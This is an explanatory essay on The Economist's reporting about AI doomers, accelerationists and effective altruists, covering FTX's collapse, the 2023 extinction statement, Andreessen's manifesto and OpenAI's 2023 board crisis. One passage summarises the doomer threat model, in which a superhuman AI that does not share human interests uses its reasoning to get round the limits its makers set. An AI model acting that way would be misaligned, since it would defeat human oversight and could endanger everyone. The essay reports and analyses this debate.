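# The Economist on AI doomers, accelerationists and effective altruists

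## The camps, and the kinds of article in which the paper covered them

The Economist is a London weekly that covers politics, business and technology from a free-market, liberal standpoint. Since late 2022 it has followed a quarrel, centred on Silicon Valley, over how dangerous artificial intelligence is and how fast companies should build it. On one side are people who fear that AI could wipe out humanity. Many of them are effective altruists, who use evidence and calculation to find the ways of doing the most good, or rationalists, a community formed around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to improve human reasoning. On the other side are accelerationists, who want AI built faster. The main articles are these:

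- *The good delusion* (November 2022): a long feature in the sister magazine *1843* on effective altruism's turn from poverty to the far future.
- *What Sam Bankman-Fried’s downfall means for effective altruism* (November 2022): a report on the movement after the collapse of FTX, the crypto exchange run by its richest donor.
- *The new tech worldview* (December 2022): a report on tech founders who find the world's progress too slow.
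- *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* (November 2023): the report that set "doomers" against "boomers" after OpenAI's board sacked its chief executive.
- *OpenAI v CloseAI* (late 2023): a further report on the same crisis, with the same two definitions.
- Henry Farrell, *AI’s Big Rift is Like a Religious Schism* (December 2023): a guest essay by a political scientist who treats both camps as sects.
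- August 2026: a report in the International section on what Silicon Valley's AI boom is doing to American charity.

The Economist prints most of its journalism without bylines, so an unsigned report is the paper's own account of events, and a leader, its word for an editorial, is its opinion. In practice, reports can also contain opinion. The unsigned report on Bankman-Fried concludes that effective altruists need new ideas as well as new funding. By Invitation publishes essays by outside authors, such as Farrell, that express only their own views. Features in *1843* are signed and often personal. *The good delusion*, for example, calls an effective-altruism group in Washington, DC, "my local group".

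Readers who ignore these differences will misjudge what the paper thinks. Three pieces addressed the label "cult", for example, but only the first gave The Economist's own judgement. Writing about effective altruism in November 2022, the paper found it "not hard to see why critics see it as something of a cult", which attributes the charge to critics. In *1843* the same month, the feature's writer denied that the movement was a cult and called it "a kind of church". A year later, Farrell applied the word to both camps without hedging.

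### Doomers and boomers

The Economist set out its working definitions of the two camps in November 2023. It described doomers as people who believe that unchecked AI poses an existential risk to humanity (a risk of extinction or permanent ruin) and therefore want stricter regulation. Boomers "play down fears of an AI apocalypse" and stress the progress AI could bring. "Doomer" is Silicon Valley slang, and many of the people it covers reject it. The label also combines a belief about danger with a view about policy, although a person can hold one without the other. The paper's example of someone worried about AI was Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, a rival that builds the same technology.

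The Economist was fairly careful in describing effective altruism. It wrote that the movement had influenced many in the doomer camp, a wording that allows for effective altruists who spend their money on malaria nets and seldom think about AI. The Free Press, an American outlet covering the same boardroom fight, made effective altruists one of the two sides and defined them by their fear of technology. This looser usage has since spread into politics. Mathur (2026) recounts in *P(doom)* that on 16 September 2026 an X account linked to America's Department of War posted a picture of Donald Trump with a caption vowing that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country".

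### How effective altruists and rationalists came to fear AI

Effective altruism began as a way of thinking about poverty. In 2009 William MacAskill, a philosophy student at Oxford, met Toby Ord, a junior research fellow. Later that year they launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to give at least 10% of their earnings to the organisations that can use the money best. Quillette (2023) traces the movement's name to October 2011, when MacAskill emailed the team at 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service, to complain that the current term was "do-gooder" and that it "sucks".

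The founding principle of effective altruism is that every person counts equally, wherever and whenever they live. MacAskill put this into practice with the quality-adjusted life year, a measure from health economics that counts a year in perfect health as one and a year in pain or illness as less. Donors can use it to compare a deworming programme with a hospital, and graduates can use it to compare careers, sometimes with odd results. By MacAskill's estimate, a doctor in an African hospital might add 300 such years annually but could save considerably more lives by running a lucrative private practice in Britain and donating the proceeds. Effective altruists call this earning to give.

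Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, extends the principle from space to time. "Distance in time is like distance in space," MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). If a stranger 1,000km away matters, so does one living 1,000 years from now, and there may be a great many future people.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended this reasoning to extinction by arithmetic in a talk in 2005. The expected number of lives saved is the cut in the probability of disaster multiplied by the number of lives at stake. With some 6bn people alive, a cut of one percentage point is worth 60m lives. Bostrom then counted the people who might live over the next 100m years if humanity settled this galaxy and its neighbours, and the same cut was worth 10³² lives. That figure implies about 10³⁴ lives at stake. Even a cut of one part in a trillion would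 then be worth 10²² lives, more than a trillion times the number of people now living. Anyone who accepts this calculation will find it hard to justify spending on anything other than preventing extinction.

Quite a few effective altruists did not accept the longtermists' conclusion. *The good delusion* follows two of them, Carla Zoe Cremer and Ben Chugg, who joined to help the poor and watched 80,000 Hours move AI and engineered pandemics to the top of its list while health care in poor countries fell. Critics found the conclusion callous because it makes the neediest people alive matter vastly less than people who do not exist yet. The argument also has a technical weakness. Bostrom himself argued in 2012 that nobody can quantify the probability of the worst technological disasters, and multiplying an unknown probability by even a huge number gives an unknown result. Longtermists reply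 that such risks have been studied too little given the damage they could do, which seems right even if one rejects the 10³² figure.

This argument would apply equally well to an asteroid or a virus. The reason to single out AI came largely from the rationalists. Farrell, who republished his essay as *The Singularity is Nigh!*, starts the story in 1993, when the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would create superhuman intelligence within three decades. Yudkowsky was at first enthusiastic about the idea. According to the Catalan newspaper Ara, he shared the hope of the extropians, a circle of techno-optimists, that a superintelligent machine would bring a golden future, and only later came to think that controlling one would be harder than they imagined. He blamed muddled thinking for the error and between 2006 and 2009 wrote the essays on clear reasoning that became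 the rationalists' creed. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, records that his Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already turned to the dangers of AI in 2005. The blog he started with the economist Robin Hanson in 2006 grew into LessWrong, the forum where people worried about AI gathered.

The doomers argue, roughly, that a machine that reasons much better than people might not share human interests, and could then use its reasoning to get round any limits its makers had set. Its makers would not get a second attempt. Longtermism gave the doomers a reason to care about even a small chance of this, and they drew on the rationalists for their reason to think the chance was not small.

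### The statement of May 2023

For years the fear of human extinction from AI was the worry of a subculture. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, showed how far it had spread when it released its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single sentence to the effect that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Its drafters kept it short so that experts who disagreed about much else could sign it.

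The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's standard textbook. The heads of three leading laboratories signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic. So did Bill Gates, several professors at Chinese universities and the chief scientific officer of Microsoft. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also noted that the leaders of Meta had not signed.

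Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, used two precedents to make his case there. Few people thought about pandemics before covid-19, he said, and by the time they did it was late to be building institutions. Countries had co-operated to reduce the danger of nuclear war, so he argued that they could co-operate on AI. He also said that nearer harms, such as misinformation and malicious use, should be dealt with at the same time.

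The list of signatories is strong evidence that fear of extinction was no longer a fringe position among the people who understood the technology best. It is weaker evidence about the size of the risk, because the one-sentence statement gives no probability or mechanism. The statement also proposes no policy, so a signatory could favour a halt, a licensing regime or merely more research, which is presumably why so many rivals could agree on it. The Economist counted 350 scientists and executives among the signatories, and observed drily that none of the companies behind the statement had paused its own work on more powerful models.

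### The builders, before e/acc had a following

A little over five months before that statement, the paper had portrayed some of the same people much more positively in *The new tech worldview*. The article can be securely dated to December 2022 because it mentions Bankman-Fried's arrest, which happened that month, and because on 14 December the paper released a podcast on the same theme, *The changing ideology of Silicon Valley*, with Adrian Daub of Stanford, whom the article also quotes.

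It is about what the investor Joe Lonsdale called a "builder class" of youngish, rich and bookish founders. The main examples are Lonsdale, Altman and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments firm Stripe. They were frustrated that progress had slowed and believed that money and brains could restart it. In 2019 Collison and the economist Tyler Cowen proposed "progress studies", an academic field to study why economic, technological and cultural advances happen and how to get more of them. Collison also co-founded the Arc Institute, which had raised $650m to try out new ways of doing science. Altman had put $375m into Helion, a nuclear-fusion company. Lonsdale's projects were political: a think-tank to bring market principles into government, and backing for a new university in Austin devoted to free speech.

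The Economist was at first sceptical of the founders' theorising. It quoted Daub as saying that such grand stories were "incredibly convenient for their business models", and it called Bankman-Fried's fall a red flag for anyone claiming to be clever enough to remake society. But it concluded, more indulgently, that the theorising would have been worth it if it inspired others to build the next great firms.

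The article presents the rationalists as one source of the builders' upbeat outlook, describing them as bloggers who wanted to rid thinking of bias and whom the investor Peter Thiel had supported in the 2000s. It does not mention the rationalists' fear of AI, although ChatGPT was already, in its words, "all the rage". The article was right that the rationalists and the optimists came out of the same Californian milieu, but it missed the quarrel between them. Within a year the paper placed rationalism's heirs and the optimists on opposite sides of a "wider divide".

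### E/acc and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto

The optimists got another label from the internet: effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which takes half its name from effective altruism, the movement it opposes. Its self-described founder is Based Beff Jezos, the social-media persona of a former Google engineer. In Farrell's account, the founder called it a "meta-religion" with its faith in a "technocapital Singularity". The Economist wrote that boomers espoused this worldview and that Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was its leading advocate.

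That is nearly right, though *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) never uses the words "effective accelerationism". Andreessen calls himself a techno-optimist, says he believes in accelerationism, and puts @BasedBeffJezos first in a list of "patron saints" that also includes Adam Smith and Andy Warhol. The paper said that the other boomers it named, such as Yann LeCun of Meta, appeared only to sympathise with effective accelerationism.

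In an essay published on 16 October 2023, Andreessen argues that everything good depends on growth, which can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, so he says only technology can sustain growth. He thinks markets are the best way to organise it, because the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among buyers and sellers and no planner can collect it. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that creators of a technology capture about 2% of its value and everyone else gets the rest. On this view, a venture capitalist who speeds up invention does more good than most charities, which directly challenges effective altruism by its own standard of doing the most good.

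Andreessen's manifesto treats AI as the most important technology because intelligence produces all the others. He calls AI a universal problem solver and lists causes of death it could prevent, from car crashes to pandemics to friendly fire in war. This leads to the manifesto's most quoted claim: "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives". If a delay holds back a cure, Andreessen regards the people who die waiting for it as casualties of the delay, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder". His historical example is nuclear power. He says the precautionary principle, the rule that one should hold back a technology until it has been shown to be safe, was invented to stop civilian reactors, and that the world has had dirtier and scarcer energy ever since. In his view, regulators don't count the victims of caution because those victims are hard to see.

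The label "boomer" covers both Andreessen and Altman only loosely, because they disagree about jobs and redistribution. Andreessen holds that free markets guarantee high employment at any level of technology and that a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals". In a 2021 essay that The Economist summarised, Altman expected smart machines to outcompete human workers and wipe out some wages, and he wanted taxation and redistribution overhauled in response.

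The two camps have a lot in common. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* lists some shared assumptions, including that AI will help determine the course of the future and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Bostrom wrote that lives are lost for every second that humanity fails to settle other galaxies. Andreessen wants 50bn people on Earth and then more on other planets. Both men consider it a loss if a wrong choice now prevents lives or cuts them short.

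They disagree about what to weigh against the lives lost to delay, and this is the manifesto's weakest point. Suppose AI could prevent 6m deaths a year, about a tenth of the world's total. A year's delay would then lead to 6m deaths. It would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, because 0.075% of 8bn people is also 6m, even without counting future generations. Andreessen offers no estimate to compare with that figure. His text mentions "existential risk" only as the first in a list of names for a "demoralization campaign", next to sustainability and tech ethics. He could fairly answer that the doomers have not measured the risk either, and that a rule of stopping for every unmeasured danger would have stopped most inventions. That is a good reason to demand better evidence from them, but it does not show that the risk is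 close to zero, as the charge of murder requires.

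## Effective altruists after the collapse of FTX

Effective altruism lost its richest donor eleven months before Andreessen published his manifesto. Sam Bankman-Fried had built FTX into a crypto exchange valued at $32bn and had promised to give away most of his fortune. In early November 2022 word spread that Alameda Research, his trading firm, might be insolvent, and customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. FTX had lent billions of dollars of their money to Alameda and could not repay them. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. MacAskill and the rest of the team behind the FTX Future Fund, through which the exchange made grants to longtermist projects, resigned the same day. A jury in New York convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

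Two of the articles on the movement, *The good delusion* and *What Sam Bankman-Fried’s downfall means for effective altruism*, came out within days of the bankruptcy. The Economist returned to the subject in January 2024 with *The “effective altruism” movement is louder than it is large*, part of a special report on philanthropy by Avantika Chilkoti. The date comes from Green (2024), who wrote in *The Rise of ‘Trust-Based Philanthropy’* on January 18th that the special report had appeared the week before.

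### Complaints from inside the movement

Linda Kinstler, who wrote *The good delusion*, had been hearing from disenchanted effective altruists for two years before FTX failed, so their complaints are not hindsight. One of her two main subjects, Carla Zoe Cremer, had interviewed for a trading job at Alameda in 2018. She spent a day trading with the other applicants and wondered why nobody asked her anything about herself. She went into research instead, and later worked on AI and existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. There she came to believe that secrecy and deference to senior people would lead the movement into groupthink. She said so gently on its online forum in July 2020. Her post was one of the most read that year, but she thought it changed nothing.

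Ben Chugg objected to the arithmetic behind strong longtermism, which holds that the interests of people alive today are insignificant next to those of everyone still to come. The philosopher Hilary Greaves and MacAskill released a working paper on the idea in 2019, and their 2021 update cut its estimate of the future population by several orders of magnitude. Chugg concluded that the estimates had always been arbitrary. He told Kinstler that "you're starting to pull numbers out of hats" and then comparing them with living children whom a donor could save from malaria.

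A longtermist could fairly reply that the argument still works with a future population a thousand times smaller. But the argument also needs an estimate of how much a given donation reduces the risk of extinction, and there Chugg's complaint is harder to answer. The philosophers themselves had doubts. MacAskill told Kinstler he was "much less sure" about the strong version than about the ordinary one. Greaves gives her own money to global-health charities and said she did not know whether this was correct or just an "incoherent mess".

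Kinstler also discusses the movement's funding. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook helped to create, had since 2017 given more than $35m to the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's umbrella body, and more than $10m to 80,000 Hours. The Future of Humanity Institute had received $7.6m. The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, had received $12m since 2018, and the Effective Altruism Foundation $1.4m since 2019. Together, the five organisations had received at least $66m.

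She calls this funding circular. Moskovitz's money pays philosophers to work out which causes matter most, and it pays 80,000 Hours to steer graduates towards those causes. The careers service's top priorities came to include "global priorities research" and "building effective altruism", which is the work the other organisations do. Effective altruists are then encouraged to donate to these same organisations. This is a problem because the people best placed to notice a donor's mistakes depend on that donor's money, though there is nothing sinister in funding research one expects to like, and many foundations do it.

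Cremer and Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risk at Cambridge, made this argument in a paper in December 2021. They wrote that letting a few rich donors and their advisers direct a whole field was "bad epistemics at best and corruption at worst". They also objected to what they called a techno-utopian approach, which treats technological maturity and existential catastrophe as the only two possible futures. They revised the paper 28 times and showed it to more than 20 readers. Some people warned the pair that they and their institutions might lose funding over it, and advised them not to publish it.

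MacAskill offered to talk, and Cremer proposed better protection for whistleblowers and more openness about funding and who gets invited to conferences. He said he wanted to support more critical work, and the movement later held a contest for criticism of itself. Cremer's impression was that he considered the existing process for raising and distributing money rigorous enough. He disputes that, and told Kinstler that he favoured "increasing donor diversity".

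The Centre for Effective Altruism denied that critics faced retaliation and said it encouraged debate. But its annual report for 2020 suggests that it was anxious about publicity. The centre logged 137 "PR cases" that year, reported knowing about 78% of interviews in advance, and described its progress in monitoring "risky actors", people who might damage the movement's reputation. Simon Jenkins, who founded a group in Birmingham, once asked on the movement's Facebook forum whether lifting people out of poverty might increase animal suffering, because richer people eat more meat. Someone from the centre phoned to tell him that the post was gone.

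Most of Kinstler's sources had left effective altruism or drifted away from it, and many would not give their names, so her feature cannot show how common such treatment was. People warned Cremer that she might lose funding, but the Future of Humanity Institute was paying for her doctorate when the feature appeared.

Kinstler's comparison of the movement with a church has the same ambiguity. She bases it partly on central control, since even picnics held by the Centre for Effective Altruism required an application. She also likens earning to give to the indulgences of the pre-Reformation Catholic church, because a rich person can win absolution by continuing to donate. The comparison with indulgences fits Bankman-Fried, whose giving earned him a good deal of trust. It fits less well for donors who paid for malaria nets, because the nets work whatever the donors' motives were.

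### Double or nothing

*What Sam Bankman-Fried’s downfall means for effective altruism* opens with an interview from earlier in 2022, in which Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried what being "risk neutral" meant to him. Cowen offered him a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the number of worlds and a 49% chance of making this world and any others disappear. A risk-neutral person accepts because he looks only at the average result. Starting from one world, that is 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02 worlds, a gain of 2%.

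Cowen then pointed out that he could keep offering the same bet. Each round multiplies the expected number of worlds by 1.02, so a risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop. After ten rounds the expected number is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22, but the chance that any world survives is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.12% (roughly one in 840). The expected number is above one only because there would be 1,024 worlds in that unlikely case. Cowen compared this with the St Petersburg paradox, in which a coin-tossing game has an infinite average payout but nobody sensible would pay very much to play. Bankman-Fried answered that the bets might also lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

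His answer depends on valuing each new world as much as the first. The first bet is worth taking only if the second world is worth more than about 96% as much as the one at stake, because 0.51 × 1.96 is almost exactly 1. With money, most people value a second million much less than the first, which is why they buy insurance.

A charitable donor who supplies only a small part of the total has a respectable case for being less cautious than that. If one donor among thousands goes bust, the malaria charities lose little, and his last dollar would have done about as much good as his first. But according to *The “effective altruism” movement is louder than it is large*, Bankman-Fried and his colleagues accounted for more than a third of the money notionally committed to the movement in 2021. FTX's customers also had not agreed to bet anything. An employee of one charity told The Economist that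 risk neutrality might make sense in the abstract, but "not when other people are depending on you".

Bankman-Fried's answer to the thought experiment is not enough to explain the fraud, since a man can give a reckless answer in an interview and still run a careful company, or steal for ordinary reasons. Moskovitz thought effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's behaviour or "provided a convenient rationalisation" for it. Bankman-Fried suggested a third possibility in messages that Vox published on 15 November, where he called his ethical positions "dumb shit", part of a game people play to win a good reputation. Axios, in *The hit to effective altruism*, took him at his word and concluded that the movement had done more for him than he had for it.

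There is some truth in that. In a profile published by Sequoia, a venture-capital firm that had invested in FTX, a colleague said that the crypto business "couldn't have taken off without EA", which supplied its first employees and funding. But the messages are poor evidence of what he believed earlier. He had followed the movement since university, long before he had a reputation to protect, and he may have had his own reasons for sounding cynical when he was facing ruin.

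MacAskill defended effective altruism by saying that anyone who committed fraud had "entirely abandoned the principles" of the movement. He cited passages in which he and Toby Ord had warned against doing harm now for the sake of a greater good later. Kahn (2022), in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, noticed a weakness in these passages, which argued partly that bad publicity would do the cause more harm than the money did good. A person who is sure he will not be caught can ignore that argument. The better utilitarian answer is that people are bad at judging when they will be caught, and should therefore treat honesty as a fixed rule. The effective altruists who knew Bankman-Fried might also have needed a rule about asking questions. Two people told The Economist that, well before the collapse, their social circles had been discussing unethical behaviour by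 him, including murky relations between his firms.

The Economist suspected that Bankman-Fried's money had discouraged effective altruists from looking closely. At his peak he was worth $26bn on paper. His Future Fund opened in February 2022 and paid out about $130m in its first four months. Nearly all effective-altruist spending had gone to global development in 2015, but in 2022 nearly 40% went to reducing existential risk. Some members decided that the movement was no longer "funding-constrained" and lacked only talented people to spend the money. The fund's early grants gave the most to effective altruism itself, which received $34m, compared with $30m for pandemics and recovery from catastrophe and $20m for AI. Kinstler's complaint about circularity therefore applied to Bankman-Fried at least as well as to Moskovitz.

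### How large the movement is, and who stayed

By January 2024 The Economist had concluded that the movement "has not imploded". It also thought the movement was smaller than its reputation suggested, estimating that it probably had no more than 10,000 active members at any time, compared with a count of 6,500 in 2019. Kinstler cites a 2019 survey of more than 2,500 members, which found that over 70% were male, more than 85% white and most aged between 25 and 34. Nearly one in ten had attended Oxford or Cambridge.

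Its funding came from an even narrower base. Rough estimates on the 80,000 Hours blog put the money committed in 2021 at $46bn. More than four-fifths of it came from two sources, Moskovitz (almost half) and FTX (over a third). The Economist rightly called the total hypothetical. FTX's share was more than $15bn, which was mostly the paper value of Bankman-Fried's companies. The Future Fund had pledged $160m by the time it failed, or about one hundredth of that share. Effective altruism had never received most of the money it lost in November 2022, although charities had begun to plan around it.

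After FTX collapsed, the remaining effective altruist groups relied more heavily on Moskovitz. GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities, had fewer donors in 2022 than the year before, but its total donations still rose because of large gifts from Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz funds. Those gifts helped the charities GiveWell recommends but did not provide the donor diversity that MacAskill said he wanted.

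The Economist's main evidence that members had stayed loyal was a survey from the end of 2022, in which 84% said they were likely still to be involved in three years' time. The figure is accurate but is weaker evidence than it seems. Sleegers and Moss, who published the survey for the research group Rethink Priorities, warned in *EA Survey 2022* that the figure might be too optimistic, because people about to leave the movement are less likely to fill in a survey about it. It also combines answers from before and after the crash. *Announcing EA Survey 2022* (2022) gives a deadline of 1 December, later extended to the 31st. Average satisfaction was 6.95 out of 10 among those who replied after FTX failed and 7.16 in the whole sample. Even these late respondents answered before the trial and a year of bad press, when it was easy to say they expected to stay.

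Other surveys by the same group give a somewhat gloomier picture. The Economist reported that many members thought their leaders had responded well. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, based on answers from December 2022, reports that around half of respondents had new concerns about the movement's central organisations, its norms and its leaders. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, asked the same questions about satisfaction a year later. Average satisfaction had fallen from 6.99 shortly after the crash to 6.77, whereas it should have risen if the shock had simply worn off.

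The three years ran out at the end of 2025. A proper check would count how many of the people who gave the 84% figure are still involved. The more recent evidence is weaker. In a reply to Lyman Stone, a critic of the movement, the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander used a figure of 10,000 committed adherents, growing by 10% a year. He added that effective altruism had not succeeded as a mass movement and had not mainly tried to, since fast growth could bring in people with other priorities. *Getting Good* (Levov, 2026) describes an effective-altruist conference at a hotel near Times Square in October 2025, with free T-shirts printed with the message that the world is awful, better than it was and capable of being much better. So the movement still holds conferences in expensive cities, but it is unclear whether the people who attend are the ones who answered in 2022.

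### What AI-safety groups received, lost and returned

In its report on the collapse, The Economist named two of the Future Fund's grantees: SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and 1Day Sooner, a public-health charity. These were reasonable choices, since the fund had spent more on pandemics than on AI. But they did not show what would happen to research on AI safety, here meaning work to prevent powerful AI from escaping human control or destroying humanity.

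*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a report from December 2022, relayed an alarming early tally by the New York Times that FTX had given or promised more than $530m to over 70 AI organisations. Of that, $500m was an investment in Anthropic, part of a $580m round that Bankman-Fried led. When FTX failed, Anthropic kept the money and FTX's creditors inherited the shares. The other organisations accounted for about $30m, which was still a large sum for small research groups.

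Future grants were the larger loss. Kahn reported that the fund had promised to give away as much as $1bn a year, much of it for similar work. He also reported that it had offered prizes at machine-learning conferences for systems that spot dangerous behaviour in neural networks. According to ABI (2023), summarising a Reuters report, some university researchers never received money the fund had promised them, while others tried to repay grants before anyone could order them to.

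Grantees had reason to worry, because American bankruptcy law allows the administrators of a failed company to recover gifts it made while insolvent in the two years before it filed. People disagreed about whether grantees also had a moral duty to repay. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on 12 November that people who had already done the work FTX paid for should not feel obliged to return their pay. *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks*, a post on the movement's forum, argued the opposite, while acknowledging that he had written out of compassion for blameless people.

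Grantees' responses depended largely on how much of their grants they had left. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, had received $1.25m and spent little of it. It said in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that other supporters were happy to replace it. By 2024 it had returned the grant, less legal and administrative costs. It acknowledged that the decision was harder for groups that had already spent the money.

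One such group, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs the rationalist forum LessWrong. It had received about $4m and had spent almost all of it by the time FTX collapsed. Lightcone says it offered FTX's estate a large part of its remaining assets, and that the estate refused without making a counter-offer.

The biggest known repayment came from Effective Ventures, the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. It announced in *EV updates* that its British and American arms had paid FTX's estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from the company in 2022. Little of this money was for AI research, but the settlement mattered to the field indirectly. 80,000 Hours sends graduates into AI safety, and the settlement allowed it to raise funds again without donors fearing that their gifts would go to FTX's creditors.

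FTX transferred at least $6.5m to the Center for AI Safety in 2022, more than five times the Alignment Research Center's grant. Bloomberg Law, in *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023), reported that the exchange's new managers had asked a Delaware court for permission to demand records of the payments. They said the centre had rejected their earlier requests, according to PYMNTS, in *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. In their request to the court, the managers did not accuse the centre of taking part in the fraud.

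Kahn had feared that the scandal would also ruin the field's reputation and put off talented students. The Economist, too, thought the loss of trust might hurt effective altruism more than the loss of money. The damage to AI safety, at least, was much smaller than feared. Only six months after FTX went bankrupt, the heads of three leading laboratories signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

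## Doomers against boomers after the sacking of Sam Altman

Less than six months after Sam Altman signed the statement on extinction, OpenAI's board sacked him. The directors announced on 17 November 2023 that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications", but gave no details. Two days later they made Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming service Twitch, interim chief executive. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, its biggest investor, offered to hire them. Altman had his job back by 21 November, and three of the four directors who had sacked him lost their seats.

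The Economist published its first report on the crisis while Sam Altman was still out of his job. The report called the events the most dramatic sign yet of the divide between doomers and boomers, and offered two explanations for that divide.

### Two philosophies and two commercial interests

One explanation was a philosophical conflict between effective altruism and effective accelerationism. OpenAI had tried to accommodate both. Its founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015 and later added a profit-making subsidiary to pay for computing power and staff. As a result, a board with a duty to humanity controlled a company that had to satisfy investors.

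The Economist then argued that there was "more going on than abstract philosophy". It wrote that doomers tended to be early movers with deep pockets and proprietary models, which a company keeps on its own servers. Boomers were more often smaller firms trying to catch up, and they preferred open-source models, which anyone can download and alter.

The early movers could easily lose their lead. In a memo leaked in May 2023, Google insiders admitted that open-source models were matching proprietary ones on some tasks and cost far less to build. They concluded that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat" to keep such competitors out. Strict rules might provide one, since large companies can afford to comply more easily than start-ups can. The Economist said only that commercial fear "may give added force" to the doomers' campaign for regulation. It was equally suspicious of venture capitalists,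 who perhaps liked open source because it gave their start-ups a cheap way to reach the frontier.

The Economist acknowledged exceptions. Meta was one of the world's richest companies, yet it had released Llama openly, betting that other people's inventions would eventually produce content to keep its users hooked. Apple avoided the subject and preferred to talk about "machine learning". Microsoft worried about safety but was "not as doomery" as Anthropic. The commercial explanation also cannot account for academics such as Yoshua Bengio, who signed the statement on extinction but had no model to sell.

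Even where the pattern holds, causation may run the other way. People who took superhuman AI seriously before most others had reason both to fear it and to start building it early. Henry Farrell writes in The Economist that Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit so that it would not avoid confronting the dangers, and that some of its staff left to found Anthropic when they thought it was avoiding them. On that account, their fear helped make them early movers, and the commercial interest came later.

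### "On the back foot"

After Altman's return, *OpenAI v CloseAI* described a shift in the industry from academic idealism to commercial pragmatism. The new directors included Bret Taylor, a former co-head of the software firm Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary. The article expected them to be more receptive to Altman's ambitions. It said Altman looked "decidedly more boomerish", as did the workers who had wanted him back, and concluded that the doomers were "on the back foot".

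This was a fair reading of the new board, but the staff's letter is poor evidence of what employees thought about AI. On the morning of the sacking, OpenAI was about to close a share sale that valued it at $86bn, and the crisis put the sale on hold. Employees with shares had a good reason to want Altman back, whatever they believed about extinction. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, was one of the four directors who sacked him. Waite (2023) notes in *Doomer vs Accelerationist* that Sutskever also signed the letter and said he deeply regretted his part in the affair.

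In *The many contradictions of Sam Altman*, the paper's business columnist, who writes as Schumpeter, instead wanted governments, and not "mercurial tech visionaries", to set the tone, because Altman's convictions on speed and safety were "still not set in stone". In 2016 Altman had a refuge in Big Sur, stocked with guns and gold, in case of rogue AIs, pandemics and other disasters. Yet two days before his sacking he told a podcast that he differed from most AI companies because "I think AI is good". He had also devised a corporate structure to restrain OpenAI's pursuit of profit, and then seemed to chafe against it.

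That advice relied on governments being steadier than Altman. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for all legal purposes, and Anthropic refused. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, then said he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign firms whose products might help spies or saboteurs. The disputed contract was worth $200m, according to The Economist's *Accelerate like hell*, but Anthropic also risked its dealings with other agencies and defence suppliers. *The squabble between America's government and Anthropic*, which disclosed that Anthropic sponsors some of The Economist's shows, concluded that the government had put itself "on the side of speed".

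A few months later the same government was holding models back. It used export controls to suspend Anthropic's two newest models for several weeks, and it made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in September Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said "We can't pause", arguing that China would not. Governments did set the tone on safety, but their position kept changing.

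### Why the board sacked Altman

There is some evidence that the sacking was a fight between doomers and boomers. Helen Toner, a director, had published an academic article criticising OpenAI's approach to safety, and Altman had reportedly tried to remove her from the board because of it. Insiders also spoke of a technical breakthrough that had alarmed Sutskever. The board then chose a man who called himself a doomer as interim chief executive.

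Shear does not fit neatly into either camp, however. In August 2023 he had posted that he was a doomer but "basically e/acc on literally everything except" the attempt to build human-level AI. A person can want faster progress in fusion, medicine and housing and still think that one technology is too dangerous to rush. So "doomer" and "boomer" are not opposite ends of a single scale of optimism about technology.

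Later accounts mostly support the board's stated reason. In March 2024 OpenAI summarised a review by the law firm WilmerHale. According to the summary, the sacking resulted from a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. On a podcast in May 2024, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

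OpenAI wrote the summary and did not publish the full review, and Toner was defending her own decision, so neither is a neutral source. But they agree that the main issue was whether the directors could believe what Altman told them. This mattered for safety because a board that is supposed to stop a dangerous product relies on the chief executive to tell it what the product does and how staff have tested it. Even a director with no opinion about extinction could have objected to being misled about that. The Economist was right to list the balance between speed and safety as one possible factor, but it went too far in presenting the whole crisis as a manifestation of the wider divide.

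### The race as the paper saw it in 2025

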